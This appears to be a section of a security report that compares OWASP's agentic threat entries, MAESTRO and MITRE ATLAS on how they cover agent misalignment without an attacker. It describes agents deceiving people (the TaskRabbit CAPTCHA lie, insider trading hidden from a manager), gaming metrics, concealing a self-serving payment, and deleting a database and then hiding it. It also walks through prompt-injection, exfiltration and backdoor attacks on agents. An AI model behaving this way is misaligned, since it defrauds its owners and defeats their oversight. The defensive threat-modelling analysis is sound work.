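OWASP defines T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, twice in the same document. The first definition, in a table that summarises all the threats, covers agents that take harmful or disallowed actions because they reason deceptively or misinterpret their goals. The threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes it from hallucination on the grounds that the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning and is more than a random error.

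That is close to this report's definition of misalignment, but somewhat wider because it includes misinterpreting goals. It might include the agent that paid Harlow Transport when the finance manager meant Harlow Timber.

The second definition is in the decision path, under the first of the six questions, where the behaviour occurs when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". A team that follows the decision path will therefore learn that T7 needs an attacker, although the definition in the table doesn't require one.

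The worked examples also cover harmful behavior with and without an attacker. In the office copilot example, an attacker plants an instruction that makes the assistant email data out of the company while giving the user a normal summary of their inbox. This is prompt injection, and the deception comes from the attacker. The home security example has no attacker. The agent puts user convenience ahead of security and approves suspicious access requests so that users won't complain.

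The expenses example combines misalignment with an attack. The company has set targets for how fast the agent should process claims, and the agent has come to value speed over security checks. An attacker exploits this to get fraudulent claims approved quickly. The misaligned preference existed before the attack, and because of it the agent would also have approved claims containing honest mistakes.

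That example suggests a way to reconcile the two definitions. An agent's willingness to skip checks is a weakness that attackers can exploit. But the second definition covers the weakness only once someone exploits it, so it would exclude the building firm's agent, which paid a bill into an old account to improve its figures.

The contradiction looks more like an editing mistake than a considered position. Many people wrote the document, and it has other inconsistencies. For example, OWASP says it has not added a new threat for supply chains because its list for language models already covers them, but a few pages later it lists supply chain compromise as T17. Elsewhere, OWASP describes misaligned and deceptive behaviour as part of an agent's drive to reach a goal "regardless of costs or consequences", which fits the first definition. That definition is therefore probably closer to what OWASP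 means by T7, although a team that follows the procedure will encounter the second.

### Where T7's scenarios come from

Below the second definition, OWASP lists five scenarios, and none of them involves an attacker. They differ greatly in how much evidence they provide.

In one, an agent pretended to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The example comes from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and spread by itself. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, who asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal the truth and should invent an excuse. OWASP calls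 this "real-world agentic deception". The worker was a real person, but the task was a test, and the researchers gave the model considerable help, although they did not tell it to lie.

The insider trading scenario also matches an experiment. In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented company that was doing badly. Managers pressured the agent to improve its results, and the agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip and gave its manager a different reason. OWASP's one-sentence version mentions illegal trades but not that the company and the market were simulated.

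The military drone story has a much weaker basis. OWASP writes that in a military simulation, an AI drone "reportedly" treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, which led to lethal actions. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a version of this story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his version, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator who kept stopping it. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken, and that he had been describing a thought experiment and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. OWASP published version 1.1 two and a half years after this correction.

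The remaining two scenarios appear to be hypothetical. In one, a trading agent puts profit ahead of the rules and makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials. In the other, an agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down.

OWASP therefore supports T7 with two experiments on a model from 2023, a retracted anecdote and two illustrations. It acknowledges that the threat is "at an early stage" and points to work by Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence has improved a great deal since then, and the tests in which current agents opened forbidden answer files would be a much better example than the drone.

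### Rogue agents in the threat list

The threat list has a separate entry, T13, for rogue agents in multi-agent systems. OWASP defines these as malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. Adversaries may introduce them deliberately, or they may come from compromised AI components. This definition is narrower than the name, which suggests an agent that has started to pursue its own aims.

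The scenarios follow the same pattern. In one, a rogue agent impersonates an agent that approves payments and inserts fraudulent transactions. In another, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent payment through several agents with few privileges, so that a series of partial approvals replaces a manual check. In a third, a group of rogue agents floods the system with tasks. In the last, called an "infectious backdoor", a compromised agent hides malicious logic in its output, and other agents absorb that logic when they use the output.

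All of these are realistic concerns for a bank that runs dozens of connected agents. None of them covers the payment agent that secretly renewed its own subscription. Nobody had compromised that agent, and it worked alone, so its owner would not have reached the question that leads to T13.

### Whether a rogue agent must first be compromised

ASI10 is also called Rogue Agents, but OWASP's explanations of it are broader and less consistent. The definition that Hughes quotes from the Top 10 begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents" that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope. Read strictly, this excludes an agent that nobody has compromised, unless it counts as malicious. An agent that hides a payment to keep itself running might, but it would be odd to call an agent malicious for deleting backups because its owner told it to reduce storage costs.

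Yet OWASP's own leaders, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, tied ASI10 to misalignment and self-directed action when they announced the list. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the overview refers to "compromised or malicious agents", while the page about ASI10 describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised". That page lists repeated injections, compromised components and behavioural drift as possible causes. The first two involve an attacker, but an agent's behaviour can drift without one.

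*OWASP ASI10*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, helps explain how the two versions could fit together. It defines the category by how an agent behaves after diverging from its purpose, not by how the divergence began. A prompt injection or a tampered component can start it, but neither is required. The entry lists reward hacking among the common patterns, and gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent deletes production backups because this is the most effective way to minimise costs. A vendor's summary is weaker evidence than OWASP's own wording, but this one agrees with Sotiropoulos's explanation of ASI10.

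On balance, ASI10 does not require an initial compromise. But the definition is unclear enough that careful readers have reached different conclusions:

- Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes compromised or malicious agents and does not mention misalignment in its summary.
- *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the same entry as "rogue agent misalignment".
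- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies ASI10 whenever an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. Agents operated by an adversary count too, but they are only one kind of case.
- *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of defences for coding agents, treats ASI10 as a risk that requires an agent to operate persistently and undetected across an environment. It therefore leaves the risk out of scope for a coding agent on a single system.

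The last reading leads the study to assign no defences to ASI10. It also fits poorly with OWASP's own example, Replit's agent, which was a coding agent. Sotiropoulos lists ASI10 among the main risks for coding tools such as Replit and Cursor, and for single agents that a company builds itself. A company building such an agent would therefore have reason to consider rogue agents under the Top 10, although it would have skipped them if it had followed the threat list's decision path.

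### Coverage of misalignment

The three entries give different answers to the first three coverage questions.

| Entry | Does it name misaligned behaviour? | Does it hold when nobody attacks? | Is there evidence without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | Yes, in its title | Yes in the threat table, no in the decision path | Yes, two experiments with GPT-4 |
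| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | No | No | No, its scenarios involve malicious or compromised agents |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Not in the quoted definition, but OWASP's leaders do when they explain it | Probably | One incident, Replit |

The evidence for ASI10 is thinner than it may seem. Sotiropoulos says the Replit agent hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted the database and then hid what it had done. The hallucination would be an ordinary error, and only the concealment suggests misalignment. In the threat list, OWASP instead attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems and to tools that ran without enough isolation. Both accounts could be true, but a company working from the second would fix its database permissions and might never ask why the agent gave false reports.

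A team can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance how it will read the entries. For T7, it can use the definition in the threat table and ignore the one in the decision path. For ASI10, the rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* is clearer than OWASP's wording, because the person classifying an event needs to know only what the agent did and what it was authorized to do. Under that rule, the building firm could classify the hidden subscription payment on discovery, without first establishing whether an attacker was involved.

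## The Cloud Security Alliance's layered model, MAESTRO

MAESTRO is a method for finding threats in a particular system, whereas OWASP's Top 10 is a list of risks chosen by its volunteers. A team divides the system into layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that pass from one layer to another. The method comes with many example threats but doesn't rank them. The team ranks threats by judging how likely each one is in its system and how much harm it would do.

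Teams can use MAESTRO and OWASP's threat list together. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider uses OWASP's threat numbers to record what could go wrong, then uses MAESTRO's layers to check which component each finding concerns.

### The seven layers

Before introducing MAESTRO in February 2025, Huang compared six older threat modelling methods, including STRIDE, and found that all of them gave too little guidance on AI. MAESTRO has seven layers, with a list of threats for each.

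| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model | Backdoor: a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data Operations | The databases and documents that the agent uses | Data tampering: someone alters a record and the agent acts on it |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The toolkits that developers build agents with | Supply chain attack: someone alters a software library before the developer installs it |
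| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agent | Lateral movement: an intruder uses one machine to reach others |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Poisoned monitoring data: false entries hide an incident |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Security controls and legal requirements | Evasion: an attacker gets past an AI agent that does security work |
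| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Business applications, users and other agents | Impersonation: an attacker poses as a legitimate agent |

Layer 6 applies to all the other layers, because each of them needs security controls. But all seven threats that Huang lists there concern AI agents used as security tools, such as one that watches a network for intruders. The list doesn't cover a firm's other controls, like payment limits or account checks.

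Some threats cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (Layer 4) to reach a running agent, then plants false data in the agent's data store (Layer 2). The model is trained on that data in its next update (Layer 1). Three specialists who each checked one layer might see only a minor server flaw, some odd records and a slightly worse model.

Huang describes six steps for an assessment:

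1. Divide the system into the seven layers, and define what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the threats for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that arise from interactions between layers.
4. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and set priorities.
5. Plan mitigations.
6. Put the mitigations in place, watch for new threats and update the analysis as the system changes.

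The second step is more thorough than OWASP's decision path, which lets a team skip whole groups of threats. The building firm skipped OWASP's entry on rogue agents because it has only one agent. With MAESTRO, the firm would still work through Layer 7, which includes malicious agents that pose as legitimate services.

### How MAESTRO spread, and the evidence for it

OWASP used MAESTRO within three months of Huang's post. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), released on 23 April, applies OWASP's threat list to systems in which several agents work together, and uses MAESTRO's layers to structure the analysis. This endorsement was not fully independent, because Huang was already a core contributor to another OWASP document, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. The Alliance has since officially adopted the framework, according to Huang's *MAESTRO Analysis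 of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026).

Huang's post on the first version of MAESTRO gives hypothetical examples but reports no test of the method, such as a comparison of the threats that teams found with MAESTRO and with STRIDE. It ends by inviting readers to use the framework and share their findings. Huang also co-wrote an early application, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, which analyzed the protocol on paper.

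OWASP's guide added three case studies: an agent that handles expense claims, a group of agents that trade on blockchains, and a protocol that connects agents to tools. Agentic Threat Modeling, a playbook based on the guide, summarises them in its *Case Studies* and describes them as plausible scenarios based on common designs and known attack patterns, rather than accounts of incidents at real organisations. They show that an analyst can use MAESTRO to produce a long list of threats, but not how many of those threats are real or whether the analyst would have missed them without it.

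Practitioners' opinions of MAESTRO are favourable but informal. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author is a friend of Huang's, calls it "a great mental model" while conceding that people can debate whether the field needs another framework. But the Cloud Security Alliance post *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* reports that most teams its author had worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their old code scanners.

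### The payment agent, layer by layer

To use MAESTRO, the building firm would first assign each part of its payment system to a layer. The language model is in Layer 1. The invoices, orders and supplier records are in Layer 2, and the scaffolding is in Layer 3. The firm rents a cloud server (Layer 4), keeps logs and counts how many bills the agent closes (Layer 5), and checks bank details before each payment (Layer 6). Layer 7 contains the finance manager, the suppliers and the bank.

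An analyst would place the injected invoice in several layers. The hidden text arrives with the documents in Layer 2, where Huang lists malicious data inserted into an agent's retrieval process. The scaffolding then passes the text to the model without checking it, which resembles the input validation attacks in Layer 3. In Layer 1, the invoice is an adversarial example, an input crafted to make a model behave unexpectedly. The false payment fits two entries in Layer 7, one about attackers who get an agent to misuse its tools and one about attackers who get it to pursue a different goal.

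Huang doesn't list prompt injection by name under any of the layers and mentions it only later in the post, as a threat to conversational agents that accept almost any input. But an analyst who knew about the attack would be very unlikely to miss it, and each of the findings suggests a different place to block it.

The backdoor is also easy to find, because Layer 1 has entries for hidden triggers and poisoned training data. The finance manager's ambiguous instruction to "pay Harlow" has no entry. An analyst who looked through the supplier records might notice the two similar names, but would have no reason to look for them based on the list for Layer 2.

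The gamed metric is harder to identify with MAESTRO. In the first step, the firm has to define the agent's goals, so it would probably write down that it judges the agent by the number of bills closed. Layer 5 has an entry called Manipulation of Evaluation Metrics, but Huang defines it as adversaries influencing benchmarks to make their own agents look better. In the firm's case, the agent improved its own figures on a target the firm had set. An analyst might think of this case from the entry's title, but after reading the definition would probably look for a dishonest vendor.

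Two entries come close to covering the concealed objective. Evasion of Detection, in Layer 5, covers agents "designed to avoid triggering alerts" by disguising their true behaviour. The payment agent disguised a subscription renewal as a timber purchase, but nobody had designed it to. Repudiation, in Layer 7, covers agents that deny actions they performed, and it doesn't require an attacker. This entry could lead the firm to compare the agent's records with the bank's, which would reveal the false label. But Huang treats repudiation as a problem of tracing actions back to an agent, so the firm might improve its logs without asking what the agent was trying to achieve.

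### Failures without an attacker in the case studies

The expense claims agent in OWASP's guide is similar to the building firm's, and several of the threats the playbook lists for it involve no attacker. The agent may approve a receipt one day and flag the same receipt the next. It may apply an old expenses policy because nobody has updated the database it searches. The most dangerous, according to the playbook, is a chain of errors in which the model invents a rule (Layer 1), the search finds a passage that seems to support it (Layer 2), and the agent approves a claim on that basis (Layer 3).

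MAESTRO can therefore help a team find accidents as well as attacks. The case studies also include blockchain agents that unintentionally cause a market crash by reacting to one another. But in all these examples the cause is an error or an unplanned interaction, and none involves an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong objective.

One of the threats listed for the expense agent shows how easily an analyst could overlook that possibility. The agent skips a validation step and goes straight to approval, which the playbook attributes to a flaw in the workflow. A developer could fix this with code that forces the steps to run in order. That code would not have stopped the building firm's agent, which ran the account check, saw it fail and looked for another account that the bank would accept.

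The playbook's procedure also focuses on attackers. In Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, the team identifies potential adversaries in the third of ten phases and threats only in the sixth. For a system with one agent, *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* lists outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised services and supply chain attackers, but not the agent itself. The form for recording a threat, in the playbook's *Templates*, has a field for "What attacker needs", which an analyst who suspected the agent of hiding a payment would have to leave blank.

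These details come from the playbook, and Huang's six steps include no separate analysis of adversaries. The playbook also directs teams to OWASP's T7, which its *Threat Taxonomy* describes as an agent deviating "from intended behavior/policies". That description doesn't require an attacker and avoids the contradiction in OWASP's own document. A team could use it to record the hidden payment if someone thought to look for one.

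### The entries on misaligned goals

Huang criticizes older methods for overlooking "an agent's goals becoming misaligned with the intended purpose". This wording describes the problem well and doesn't mention an attacker, but no layer of MAESTRO has a matching entry.

The entry in the layers closest to misalignment is Agent Goal Manipulation, in Layer 7, which Huang defines as "Attackers manipulating the intended goals of AI agents". This is goal hijacking, which requires an attacker. A later passage on single-agent systems has the same limitation. Its example is an agent meant to maximise some value, whose goal an attacker changes to minimising it.

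The term misalignment appears again among the threats that cross layers. Huang describes Goal Misalignment Cascades, in which one agent's goals go wrong, for instance because someone has poisoned its data in Layer 2, and the problem spreads to the agents it interacts with. Data poisoning is an attack, but Huang offers it only as an example, so the definition would also fit an agent whose goals went wrong during ordinary training. If the building firm had a second agent that chose suppliers, that agent might learn from the payment agent's records that merchants with failed account checks still got paid, and stop avoiding them.

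This entry covers the spread of misalignment from one agent to another, so a firm with only one agent would have no reason to use it. MAESTRO has no entry for the misalignment of the first agent.

Another threat that crosses layers, Privilege Escalation, covers "An agent or attacker gaining unauthorized privileges". Because the entry lists the agent separately from the attacker, it would apply to an agent that gave itself access to the firm's archive to finish a task. It classifies the agent's action without addressing the reason for it.

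| Entry in version 1 | Does it name misaligned behaviour? | Does it hold when nobody attacks? | Is there evidence without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Manipulation | No | No | No |
| Goal Misalignment Cascades | Yes, in its title | Yes, but only where several agents interact | None in the 2025 post |
| Privilege Escalation | No | Yes | None in the 2025 post |
| Repudiation | No, although it covers an agent's denials | Yes | None in the 2025 post |

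The wider list has the same emphasis. Of the 50 threats in Huang's seven layers, only about six clearly could happen without an attacker, such as private data leaking into logs through a configuration mistake. Layer 1 is where an analyst would most naturally look for an objective that a model had picked up in training, but all six of its threats are attacks on the model or its data.

Huang does mention alignment in one of the general mitigations, formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a precise specification. The building firm would struggle to apply it because the firm did not build the model and would first have to define exactly what counts as paying a bill properly in every case.

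### Version 2

The Alliance released a second version for open peer review on 22 June 2026, and it still carried the peer review label in September. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the framework from seven layers to ten and arranges them in three operational domains. A companion paper released on the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), sets out the architecture:

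- Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
- Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution.
- Layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

Version 1 had one layer that cut across the rest, while version 2 has several, which deal with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. Together they enforce what the Alliance calls a Trust Control Plane, a central set of controls over what agents may do. The building firm's spending limits and account checks would fit there more naturally than in the old Layer 6, which lists threats to AI security agents.

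The addition of safety may be the most important change for misalignment, since safety normally includes harm that nobody intended. But the Alliance's summary of the new version does not define safety or mention misalignment. It also lists four subjects for the cross-cutting layers, while the governance domain has only three layers, so safety may share a layer with another subject.

The summary introduces a broader term, Agency Risk, for the danger from systems that act directly on a company's infrastructure. It compares "compromised agentic systems" to insider threats, meaning people who misuse access their employer gave them. The comparison could suit misalignment well, since an insider such as a bookkeeper who steals usually has their own motive and doesn't need to be recruited by an outsider. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, advises teams to treat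 AI agents in general as potential insider threats. The Alliance's wording is narrower because it covers only agents that have been compromised.

Judging by its summary, version 2 does no better than version 1 on the first three coverage questions. The summary does not name misalignment, its central comparison assumes a compromised agent, and it cites no incident or experiment. However, the companion paper links its architecture to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, so a team that follows the link will reach ASI10, Rogue Agents, which probably covers agents that nobody has compromised.

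### Whether misalignment belongs to a layer

MAESTRO's main strength is that analysts who use it have to look at every component, including the dull ones. To illustrate Layer 3, Resilient Cyber describes a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that let outsiders take full control of servers without logging in. A team that considered only attacks using hidden text in invoices would not have looked for this flaw.

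Huang makes a similar case for applying the layers to incidents. People tend to focus on the model when they describe an incident, so companies respond by training it to refuse more requests instead of fixing the faulty server configuration. Examining each layer in turn makes the configuration harder to ignore.

But misalignment is a property of behaviour and may not belong to any single component. When the payment agent sends money to the merchant's old account, the server is secure, the scaffolding does what its developers intended, the archive contains a real record, and the account check correctly reports a failure. The problem arises because a model that tends to chase targets (Layer 1) has a badly chosen target (Layer 5) and access to old accounts (Layer 2). An analyst could inspect those layers one at a time and find nothing that looked like a threat.

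Misalignment could be placed in Layer 1, since any learned preference is part of the model, and Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Layers* includes "model alignment" in that layer's focus. But the rest of the system also affects how often a model misbehaves. When Phan and colleagues gave one model different scaffolding, its average cheating rate more than doubled. An assessment of the model alone could have missed that difference.

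Huang's analysis from August 2026 comes closest to a reply. It covers two disclosures from the previous month, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into outside organisations' systems. No outside attacker had directed them. Huang found that both cases involved all seven layers but had almost opposite causes. OpenAI's models had looked for the answers to their test, which Huang calls specification gaming and labels "L1 misaligned". Anthropic's models were told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Huang labels this case "L1 mistaken".

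Huang concludes that the threats "live in the seams" between layers, and that a separate checklist for each layer would miss some of them. For example, one layer contained a statement that there was no internet access, but another contained a working connection. The building firm would have a similar mismatch if it told its agent never to pay an account that had failed a check, but its payment software allowed the payment.

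This is a good defence of the third step, in which the team looks for threats across layers. But it also means the objection is partly right, since the layers alone are not enough. Huang was explaining events after the companies had published what their agents did and some of the models' reasoning. "Misaligned" and "mistaken" match none of the threats in Layer 1, so an analyst working before the tests would not have found either on the list. Huang's analysis supplies the evidence without an attacker that the 2025 post lacked. That evidence shows that misalignment happens, but it does not test whether MAESTRO helps a team anticipate it.

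*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes adding metric overfitting, among other failures, to the guide. Until such an entry exists, a team can add a question to the third step, asking how an agent could meet each target the team has given it without doing the job. The building firm would then have a reason to compare the count of closed bills with the accounts the agent can reach, and might notice the archive. The question would not reveal the hidden subscription payment, because nobody had given the agent a target that involved keeping itself running. To anticipate that payment, the firm would have to include the agent among the possible threat actors.

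## MITRE ATLAS and its catalogue of adversary techniques

MITRE wrote ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) to record what adversaries do to AI systems, so it is harder to treat a company's own agent as a possible threat actor with ATLAS than with MAESTRO. MITRE started the catalogue in 2020, before companies were using language models as agents, and many of the early case studies are about fooling malware detectors and facial recognition.

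### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

MITRE took the structure of ATLAS from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. A tactic is what the adversary wants at one step of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants. Mitigations are defences, and case studies describe whole attacks as a series of techniques.

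One ATLAS tactic, Credential Access, is stealing account names and passwords. One technique is to read an agent's configuration files, where developers often leave passwords for the agent's tools for convenience. A suitable mitigation is to give the agent only the permissions its task requires, so that stolen passwords give an attacker less access.

The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, so an analyst who knows one catalogue can navigate the other. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an adversary can reach a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing all its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack, for example by training a copy of the target model to practise on.

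ATLAS also lists the kinds of system each technique applies to. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 119 apply to agents, and 27 of those apply only to agents.

### Data theft through an agent's tools

One of the 27 is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). Exfiltration means getting stolen data out of a system. According to its description, an adversary can use any tool that lets an agent write or send something, such as an email account or a customer database. The adversary gets the agent to put sensitive information into the tool's inputs, so the theft looks like an ordinary email or document update.

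At the building firm, an attacker might hide instructions in an invoice for the payment agent to email a list of suppliers' bank details to an "auditor". The email tool would work as its developers intended, and the logs would show a normal message from the firm's own account.

The description gives a second route, in which the tool itself is malicious. In a related entry, MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the message the user asked for and secretly copies it to the adversary.

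The remaining fields give the dates MITRE created the entry (30 September 2025) and last changed it, the type of system it applies to (agents only), and a maturity grade, which shows how much evidence there is that the attack works. Many entries also cite sources or link to an equivalent technique in ATT&CK, but this one does neither.

ATLAS lists mitigations as separate entries. One that suits this technique restricts an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered the model's context, which is close to the rule David C recommends.

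A 2025 case study shows how an attacker can combine the steps. Researchers at the security vendor Zenity built a customer service agent modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. They first identified an email inbox that the agent managed, then sent it prompt injections to find out which data and tools the agent had. Finally, they wrote a prompt that made the agent collect private customer records and email them out. Microsoft, whose software the agent ran on, blocked the prompts they used, although others may still work.

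### How entries get in

People outside MITRE can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and MITRE also works with companies that have done their own research. The first large set of agent techniques came from Zenity, which was also represented on OWASP's review board. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques, which it and MITRE adapted from Zenity's open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and finding out what triggers it to act. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2025), list the same 14 under September 2025, plus a new type of prompt injection.

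MITRE revises entries after publishing them. In Zenity's announcement, the technique for stealing data through a tool required the adversary to use prompts. The current version also covers malicious tools, which need no prompt.

Real attacks can lead to new entries too. Microsoft's incident response team found malware, which it named SesameOp, that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. The traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI product. Zenity helped turn this into a case study, which inspired a technique called AI Service API. That was one of five techniques Zenity contributed to the first update of 2026. Another, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that trick an agent into clicking a button or copying harmful code.

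A larger group of companies contributes through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, name 16 participants, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and five banks. The project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. It also made proposals easier to submit, and MITRE moved to monthly releases.

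In February 2026, MITRE published *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), an investigation of security incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw. The team matched each incident to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order in which the attacks unfolded. This let the team identify "chokepoint" techniques, which adversaries rely on and which are good places for defenders to intervene.

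Seven ATLAS entries date from the last days of January, and some probably came from this work. One covers agents that accept connections from any website, and another covers adversaries who escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) by changing an agent's settings. The investigation studied how an adversary could exploit OpenClaw, which is a different problem from Andrew's.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
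|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |

Agents account for much of this growth. Of the 27 agent-specific entries, 26 date from the end of September 2025 or later, and the other is an older technique about plugins that MITRE renamed. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release also added techniques that target or use AI, so analysts may now need to check both catalogues.

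### Maturity grades

The September 2025 release also introduced the maturity grades. MITRE defines three:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or a red team exercise (an authorised attack that tests a system's defences).
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

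| Techniques and sub-techniques | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents | 3 | 16 | 8 | 27 |
| All that apply to agents | 14 | 63 | 42 | 119 |
| Whole catalogue | 18 | 92 | 68 | 178 |

About 30% of the agent-specific entries have the top grade, compared with 38% of the whole catalogue. Two or three upgrades would remove that difference. More significantly, 16 of the 27 agent-specific entries rest on demonstrations. The grades distinguish demonstrations from real incidents, whereas OWASP's leaders listed the two together when they introduced the Top 10.

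The grades are not entirely consistent. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is graded Realized, but the more general AI Agent Tool Invocation is graded only Demonstrated, even though a threat actor can't destroy data through an agent's tool without invoking the tool.

The top grade also requires a threat actor, so some of the most damaging incidents don't count towards it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups did what the data destruction entry describes, using the same kind of access. But no adversary directed it, so the incident doesn't count as evidence for the technique.

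### Where ATLAS mentions unintended behaviour

All 16 tactic descriptions in ATLAS begin with "The adversary is", and none of the tactics, techniques or mitigations mentions misalignment. Five techniques and sub-techniques refer to unintended behaviour or actions, but in each case an adversary causes them, for example through a prompt injection. ATLAS also covers hallucinations that an adversary can exploit. An adversary can find out which non-existent software packages a model tends to recommend, then publish malicious software under one of those names.

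The ATLAS technique Deploy AI Agent comes closest to describing an agent that makes its own choices. The adversary launches an agent inside the victim's systems, gives it a goal and tools, and lets it decide how to proceed. MITRE adds, "This also represents a loss of control for the adversary." The building firm took the same risk when it gave its payment agent a target and access to the bank, but ATLAS has no technique for a legitimate owner who loses control of an agent.

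MITRE ATLAS includes alignment among its mitigations. MITRE recommends training agents to make decisions that support the goals of the organisation and its users, and to stay within their assigned task. It also warns that further training can remove alignment a model has already learned. This could happen without an attack. But the techniques in ATLAS only cover adversaries who overcome a model's alignment, for instance by jailbreaking it (getting it to ignore its safety rules), so none covers an agent that was never well aligned.

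Some other mitigations would also make sense without an adversary. MITRE recommends human approval for consequential actions and limits on how often an agent can retry a task or how much it can spend. A team could therefore find a useful control for misalignment in ATLAS, but the techniques would not lead the team to look for one.

### The five causes of the wrong payment

ATLAS describes the injected invoice in more detail than OWASP's lists or MAESTRO do. It has an entry for each of the six steps in the fraudster's attack.

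| What happens | ATLAS entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster poses as the timber merchant | Impersonation | Realized |
| The fraudster hides instructions in white text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
| The invoice reaches a mailbox that the agent reads | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
| The agent follows the hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
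| The agent changes the supplier record and pays | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |
| The firm loses $48,000 | Financial Harm | Realized |

The firm could try to stop the attack at any of the first five steps. It could check the sender, strip hidden text from invoices, keep outside email away from the agent, or require approval before bank details change.

A closely related case study dates from August 2024, when Zenity's researchers emailed false bank details for a supplier to a system that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. The email included instructions that made Copilot ignore all other sources. A user who asked for the supplier's bank details before making a transfer would have received the attacker's account number, along with a reference that made the answer look trustworthy.

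The backdoor falls under Training Data Poisoning, which has the top grade. A separate entry describes the trigger, which at the building firm was the string in the invoice's reference number. But MITRE lists that entry only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, so a team that checked only techniques for agents would miss it.

ATLAS has no entry for the other three causes. When the finance manager typed "pay Harlow what we owe", nobody was trying to harm the firm. The agent that paid an old account to improve its figures caused a financial loss, but MITRE defines Financial Harm as a loss from theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to give the adversary money. The hidden subscription payment resembles a technique in which an adversary controls a victim's agent and tells it not to report what it is doing, but the firm's agent concealed the payment without being told to.

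MITRE could cover the gamed metric and the concealed objective only by allowing the agent itself to count as the adversary. That change would still leave out the ambiguous instruction, because the agent was trying to do what the manager wanted. Even the gamed metric would fit awkwardly, because the agent searched an archive it had permission to use and was trying to close a bill for the firm, not steal from it.

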